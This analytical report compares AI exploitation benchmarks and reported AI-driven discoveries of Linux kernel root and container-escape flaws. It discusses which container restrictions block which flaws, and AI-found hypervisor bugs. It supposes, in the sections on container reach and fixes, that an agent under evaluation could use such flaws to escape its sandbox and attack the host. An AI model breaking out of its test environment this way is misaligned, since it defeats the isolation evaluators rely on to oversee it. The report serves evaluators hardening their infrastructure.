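Opus 4.6 produced 92% of the Linux primitives in KEX-bench when it had an example trigger, but it solved 0.5% of the kernel tasks in ExploitGym, for which every agent also gets a trigger.

| | KEX-bench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6's score | 14 of 25 without an example trigger, 23 of 25 with one | 1 of 193 |
| Goal | One primitive | A complete exploit that leaves the sandbox and reads the flag |
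| The patch | Provided | Withheld |
| Are the tasks solvable? | At least 23 of 25, since Opus 4.6 solved them | Unknown for many |
| Tools | A kernel debugger, a memory-error detector and feedback from the verifier | General coding tools, with none supplied specially for exploitation |
| Limit | 200 tool calls | 2 hours |

Opus 4.6 solved one of ExploitGym's 193 tasks, probably in part because it was good at individual steps but couldn't combine them. If a complete exploit needed four primitives and the agent had a 92% chance of producing each one, independently of the others, it would succeed about 72% of the time (0.92⁴). Even at 56% each, the rate without an example trigger, it would succeed about 10% of the time, or on about 19 tasks.

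The number of steps therefore can't easily explain the whole gap. Some of it must come from other differences, such as flaws that nobody can exploit, the missing patch, or the lack of a verifier to confirm each step. Without a verifier, an agent in ExploitGym may base its next steps on a write to kernel memory that never happened, a mistake that an agent in KEX-bench would discover before trying anything else.

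The limits on effort don't obviously favour either benchmark. Opus 4.6 averaged 286 model calls and about 67 minutes per ExploitGym task, usually stopping before the two-hour limit. But model calls and tool calls are different units, and the averages cover ordinary programs and V8 as well as the kernel.

A fair comparison would use one set of flaws with the same tools and limits, and record whether the agent triggered the flaw, gained a primitive and reached the flag in each attempt. Until somebody runs that test, the two results support a narrower conclusion. In the first half of 2026, Opus 4.6 could usually do a well-defined piece of kernel exploitation when given good tools and an example, but it almost never completed an exploit under ExploitGym's rules.

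### Newer models

The May results, in which the best model solved 17.5% of ExploitGym's tasks, understate what the best models can do now. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Part of this rise may come from a difference in scoring. The 17.5% counts only exploits of the assigned vulnerability. Mythos Preview's score in May was 25% when every captured flag is counted. If OpenAI's figures also count every flag, the fairer comparison is from 25% to 42%, which is still a large rise in four months.

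Neither score is specific to the kernel, and 705 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks don't involve it. If Astra's 42.4% covers all 898 tasks, it solved about 381. The kernel made up 18% of GPT-5.5's successes in May and 8% of Mythos Preview's. Very roughly, those shares would give Astra about 70 or 29 kernel tasks, both more than GPT-5.5's 22. OpenAI also describes Astra as significantly better than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Current models can therefore probably exploit more of the 193 kernel flaws than any model could in May.

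Familiarity with old flaws may account for some of the higher scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a separate benchmark of known V8 flaws. It scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze. The newer flaws may be harder, but OpenAI warns that earlier exposure to historical flaws may have inflated the 100%, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one.

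The kernel benchmarks may have the same problem. Patch-to-PoC found little difference between flaws from before and after a model's training cutoff, but it tested only whether models could trigger the flaws. A published exploit contains much more that a model could remember, including the choice of kernel objects and the order of the steps. Some of ExploitGym's kernel flaws have published exploits, which have had more time to enter the training data of the models that laboratories are testing now than of those that Wang and colleagues tested in May.

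## New kernel vulnerabilities found and exploited by AI

Existing patches can protect a shared host from the flaws in these benchmarks, but not from unreported flaws, which AI systems began finding and exploiting in large numbers in 2026. A fully patched kernel is therefore no longer a dependable boundary between containers that hold the most capable agents. It is unclear how weak the boundary has become, because an agent in a container can reach only some of the new flaws, and nobody appears to have measured how many.

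### OpenAI's search of the kernel

The largest of these searches took place in mid-October 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes one run of a system that finds Linux kernel flaws, exploits them and writes patches. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes five stages:

1. Agents choose parts of the kernel that matter for security and that a low-privileged user can reach, then search them for possible flaws.
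2. Agents try to reproduce each possible flaw in a sandbox and keep evidence of what the running kernel did.
3. Agents test whether an attacker could use the flaw to read secret information or become root, and write a program that proves it.
4. Agents write a patch.
5. Security researchers review the exploit, the patch and the proposed severity before OpenAI reports the flaw to the kernel's maintainers.

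The first stage narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel's code, according to *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), an article on the Russian open-source news site OpenNET.

| Result | Number | Share of reproduced flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 | – |
| Reproduced flaws | 1,724 | 100% |
| Flaws with a working root exploit | 948 | 55% |
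| Flaws with a working information leak | 291 | 17% |

At least 485 of the reproduced flaws gave neither kind of exploit.

The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or about $1,280 per root exploit, including spending on flaws that didn't yield one. Hacking contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a similar exploit, according to OpenNET. The Hacker News' headline gives 30 hours for the whole run, but in the article's quotation from OpenAI, 30 hours is the time taken to reproduce the 1,724 flaws, so the exploits may have taken longer.

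### The kernel, its settings and the starting access

The attacker in these tests starts as an unprivileged local user, like an agent with an ordinary account on a VM. The agents checked the flaws in isolated virtual machines, as Leong (2026) also reports in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*.

The exploits had to work with common defences switched on. OpenNET lists four: KASLR; SMEP, which stops the processor from running an ordinary program's code with kernel privileges; SMAP, which restricts the kernel's access to ordinary programs' memory; and a check on data copied between the kernel and those programs. The result is considerably stronger than ExploitGym's main scores because those came from tests with the optional defences off.

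OpenAI describes the target only as "a commonly used Linux distribution". Neither The Hacker News nor OpenNET names it or gives a kernel version. They also don't say whether ordinary users could create user namespaces, which on many systems determines how much kernel code an ordinary account can reach. Until those details and the flaws are public, an administrator can't tell how many of the 948 affect a particular server.

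### A stronger model on the same harness

The model was GPT-6 Cyber, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which quotes Axios. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, and OpenAI released it to selected customers on 5 November. OpenNET instead names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, but that doesn't fit OpenAI's description of "an upcoming cyber model".

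Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 working exploits with the same testing software. GPT-6 Cyber produced 5.7 times as many. If it also had a larger budget, part of the increase came from that. OpenAI's June figure of 24 root exploits by GPT-5.5-Cyber is weaker evidence about the models because OpenAI reported it before building the full system.

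OpenAI says the agents used at least ten exploitation techniques that it believes were new. If it is right, the agents did more than apply published techniques to new vulnerabilities.

### Mythos Preview's Linux exploits

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had reported a smaller result with Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two, three or sometimes four Linux flaws to gain root access. For example, one flaw might reveal where the kernel is in memory, while another lets the attacker change the kernel. The researchers ran exploits for new flaws on hardened systems with all defences enabled.

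Mythos Preview also found kernel flaws that an attacker can trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not built a working remote exploit from any of them, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to Linux's layered defences. All its successful Linux exploits therefore started from an account on the machine, a kind of access that an agent under test already has.

The search software ran each project in a container cut off from the internet. For the kernel, it presumably booted a VM inside the container, as KEX-bench does.

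Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025, from which the model chose 40 that looked exploitable. It wrote a working root exploit in more than half of its attempts, far above its 6% success rate on ExploitGym's kernel tasks. Choosing its own targets surely helped, and it could also use additional flaws in its exploits.

Anthropic published details of two of these exploits. Both need the capability to administer networks, which ordinary users lack on most hardened machines. A default Docker container also lacks it, and Docker's default filter stops a program from obtaining it by creating a user namespace. As written, the two exploits would therefore fail in a default container, though they give root elsewhere. The researchers say other exploits, for flaws that were still unpatched, needed no special permissions.

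### Copy Fail and GhostLock

Two flaws that researchers found with AI in 2026 are easier to examine, because their details are public.

Copy Fail had been in Linux since 2017. The finders' page, *Copy Fail*, says that an ordinary local account is enough to exploit it and that the same small program gave root on all four distributions they tested: Ubuntu 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and SUSE 16. These ran kernels from 6.12 to 6.18, so recent versions were also vulnerable. The exploit does not depend on lucky timing and, according to the finders, works every time.

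Like Dirty Pipe, Copy Fail lets an attacker alter the kernel's cached copy of a file. Containers on one host can share that copy, and the finders say an attacker can use the flaw to move from one container to another and to take over the host.

Bugcrowd, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, credits the discovery to Xint Code, an AI system from the security company Theori that worked for about an hour from a single prompt. The finders' page describes a larger human role. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Xint, first suspected that an interaction between two parts of the kernel might hide flaws, and Xint Code then searched the kernel's cryptographic code for them.

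GhostLock is a Linux kernel vulnerability that dates from version 2.6.39, released in 2011. Nebula Security's AI system, VEGA, found it, and the company announced it in July 2026. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that an attacker with an ordinary account can use it to become root in about five seconds, with a 97% success rate. Nebula's researchers also report using it to escape from containers.

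| Finding | Age when announced | Starting access | Reachable from a default container? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | 9 years | Ordinary account | Yes with Docker's older filter, no with its current one |
| GhostLock | 15 years | Ordinary account | Probably, since the finders report container escapes |
| Mythos Preview's combined exploits | Not published | Ordinary account | Unknown |
| OpenAI's 948 flaws | Not published | Ordinary account | Unknown for most |

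The two flaws went unpatched for 9 and 15 years, so even fully updated hosts had them. The Copy Fail team then withheld its exploit for a month while distributions prepared their updates. An agent that finds such a flaw during a test can also exploit it before the host has a patch, and it has made no commitment to wait.

### How many flaws an agent can reach from a container

An exploit that gives an ordinary user root on a normal machine does not necessarily allow escape from a container, because a seccomp filter, an unloaded module or a ban on new user namespaces may block access to the vulnerable code. These limits could make many of OpenAI's 948 flaws unusable for container escape, because the agents selected code that low-privileged users can reach, and such users can often reach more kernel code on an ordinary machine than in a container. Networking flaws, which dominated Patch-to-PoC,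 are likely to be affected.

Root in a default Docker container can send raw network packets, which an ordinary account on the host normally can't. An agent that starts as root in a container might therefore reach a few kernel flaws that OpenAI's unprivileged user could not.

A filter can block Copy Fail much more easily than GhostLock. Copy Fail requires a type of socket that few programs use, so Docker could refuse it by default with little disruption. The finders recommend that block for untrusted containers even on patched hosts, and say that disabling the affected module breaks nothing measurable on most systems. Bugcrowd advises patching at the normal pace where such a block is already in place. GhostLock is in the code for futexes, which ordinary programs use to coordinate their work, so a filter that refused futexes altogether would stop much of the software in the container.

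OpenAI also tried the exploits in the kernelCTF environment, which deliberately exposes less of the kernel. According to OpenNET, 21 of the root exploits and 25 of the information leaks worked there. The 21 root exploits are 2.2% of the 948.

The share reachable from a default Docker container could be higher or lower than that percentage, because kernelCTF has its own kernels and restrictions. An exploit could fail in kernelCTF because the kernel lacks the flaw, because something blocks the exploit, or because nobody has adapted it to that kernel.

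Even 2.2% amounts to many ways to break a boundary, and an attacker needs only one. Participants demonstrated 26 root exploits in kernelCTF in all of 2026, so OpenAI's single run, with 21 exploits that worked there, came close to a year's output. The run's full cost divided by 21 is about $58,000 per exploit, near the top of the range that contests pay. This probably overstates the cost of such an exploit, because the run was not aimed at kernelCTF.

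Anyone who has the 948 exploits could fairly easily measure directly how many work from inside a container. They could run each one from an ordinary account in a fresh VM, then from a default Docker container in an identical VM, and count how many give root on the VM in each case. That takes 1,896 runs, or 316 machine-hours at ten minutes each. Failures in the container would need a closer look, because an agent might be able to change the exploit so that it works. The container count would therefore be a minimum. Repeating the test with user namespaces allowed, or with Docker's older filter, would show which restriction blocks the most exploits.

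### Flaws in the hypervisor

The same searches also found weaknesses in the software meant to contain a kernel exploit. In OpenAI's run, an agent trying to exploit a kernel flaw kept crashing its VM. It traced the crashes to a bug in QEMU, the software that isolated the test, and included the bug in its report. An agent at the next stage wrote an exploit for QEMU, according to OpenNET, which doesn't say whether that exploit reached the physical machine.

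In April, Mythos Preview had found a flaw in another hypervisor, which cloud providers or other businesses run in production. The flaw let a VM write to the physical machine's memory outside the area allotted to the VM. Carlini and colleagues say that the model could easily have used the flaw to crash the machine but did not manage to take it over. All three kernel benchmarks run their VMs under QEMU, so flaws of this kind matter to evaluators too, although a VM is still a stronger boundary than a shared kernel.

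### Each find is also a fix

OpenAI reports that maintainers are moving quickly to remove the flaws. Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of them were under public discussion by 5 November. Fixing one flaw can disable an exploit that combines several. If every laboratory reports what it finds, a patched kernel could eventually be safer than it was before these searches began.

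OpenAI's agents wrote patches, but headlines that call the flaws "patched" are premature. A patch protects a host only after maintainers accept it, the distribution ships it, and the administrator installs it and reboots. In April, over 99% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found in all kinds of software were still unpatched.

The maintainers' situation seems to be changing quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers who describe themselves as "completely overwhelmed" by the volume. But Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI produced more fixes than bug reports for BPF, the kernel code that runs eBPF programs. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that Torvalds thought in November that the worst might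 be over.

The number of patches could peak while many flaws remain. GPT-6 Cyber found far more flaws than GPT-5.6 Sol with the same software, so fixing everything one model can find may still leave many flaws for the next model to find. The October search also skipped 93% of the code, although the agents presumably skipped the less promising parts.

Comparing the two models' lists would help show how many flaws remain. Suppose both models searched the same kernel and 150 of Sol's 166 exploitable flaws were also among GPT-6 Cyber's 948. GPT-6 Cyber would then have found about 90% of Sol's flaws. If it found the same share of all the exploitable flaws in that code, the total would be about 1,049 (948 × 166 ÷ 150), with about 85 on neither list. If the lists shared only 83 flaws, the estimated total would be 1,896, with about 865 on neither list. Both estimates are probably too low, because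 models tend to find the same easy flaws.

The fixes reduce the risk for an evaluator running containers today, but the risk is still not small. Attacking the host is expensive compared with a normal test attempt, which cost about $35 with GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym. However, a laboratory that runs 2,000 such attempts spends $70,000, more than the roughly $58,000 that each of OpenAI's kernelCTF exploits cost. Few agents would spend their whole budget attacking the host, and an agent with an easier way to solve its task has little reason to. A laboratory that counts on this is still relying on the agents' choices. Patching remains worthwhile, but the strongest agents' runs also need to be separated by a hypervisor.

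### Testing on known flaws and on new ones

A model's high score on a fixed set of known flaws may partly reflect memorisation. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported, although its training data may include similar ones. Carlini and colleagues switched to searching for new flaws partly for this reason, and partly because Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum score on most of their existing tests.

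Searching for new flaws also tests more of an attacker's work than ExploitGym does. The agent has to choose where to look, recognise a flaw, prove it is real and decide whether to pursue it. ExploitGym supplies the flaw and a trigger for it, so it tests only the steps after that.

Others can repeat a test that uses a fixed set of tasks. A laboratory can give next year's model the same 193 kernel tasks that Wang and colleagues used this year. A search for new flaws is different each time, because once maintainers fix the flaws that one model has found, the next model faces a harder kernel. Testing the next model on the old kernel doesn't solve the problem, because by then the fixes are public and may be in its training data.

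The count of 948 also can't be converted into a success rate, because nobody knows how many exploitable flaws the kernel contained in October. A larger budget would probably have raised the count. The clearest way to compare models is to run several on the same frozen kernel, with equal budgets, before anyone publishes the flaws. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to this.

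The two kinds of test can give very different impressions of progress. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, about one and a half times GPT-5.6 Cyber's 32.1%, but in the kernel search it produced 5.7 times as many exploits as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two comparisons use different earlier models, and most ExploitGym tasks don't involve the kernel. The search also leaves more room for a strong model to outperform others, because a count of new flaws isn't capped the way a percentage score is.

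Outsiders can't check newly found flaws right away, because publishing the details would help attackers. Anthropic instead published a cryptographic hash of each unreleased report, which is a short fingerprint of its text. It committed to releasing the reports once the disclosure process ends, at most 135 days after it tells the maintainers. Once a report is out, readers can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April. Until then, they can't check whether the exploit works.

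A benchmark that regularly replaced its tasks with recently fixed vulnerabilities would combine some of the advantages of both. If each kernel release brings close to 2,000 vulnerabilities, designers would have plenty that are newer than any model's training data. They would need a working exploit for each one they used, and would have to test several models before the set became outdated. They could also run each exploit from a default container to measure how many of the vulnerabilities are reachable from there, a figure that is currently missing.
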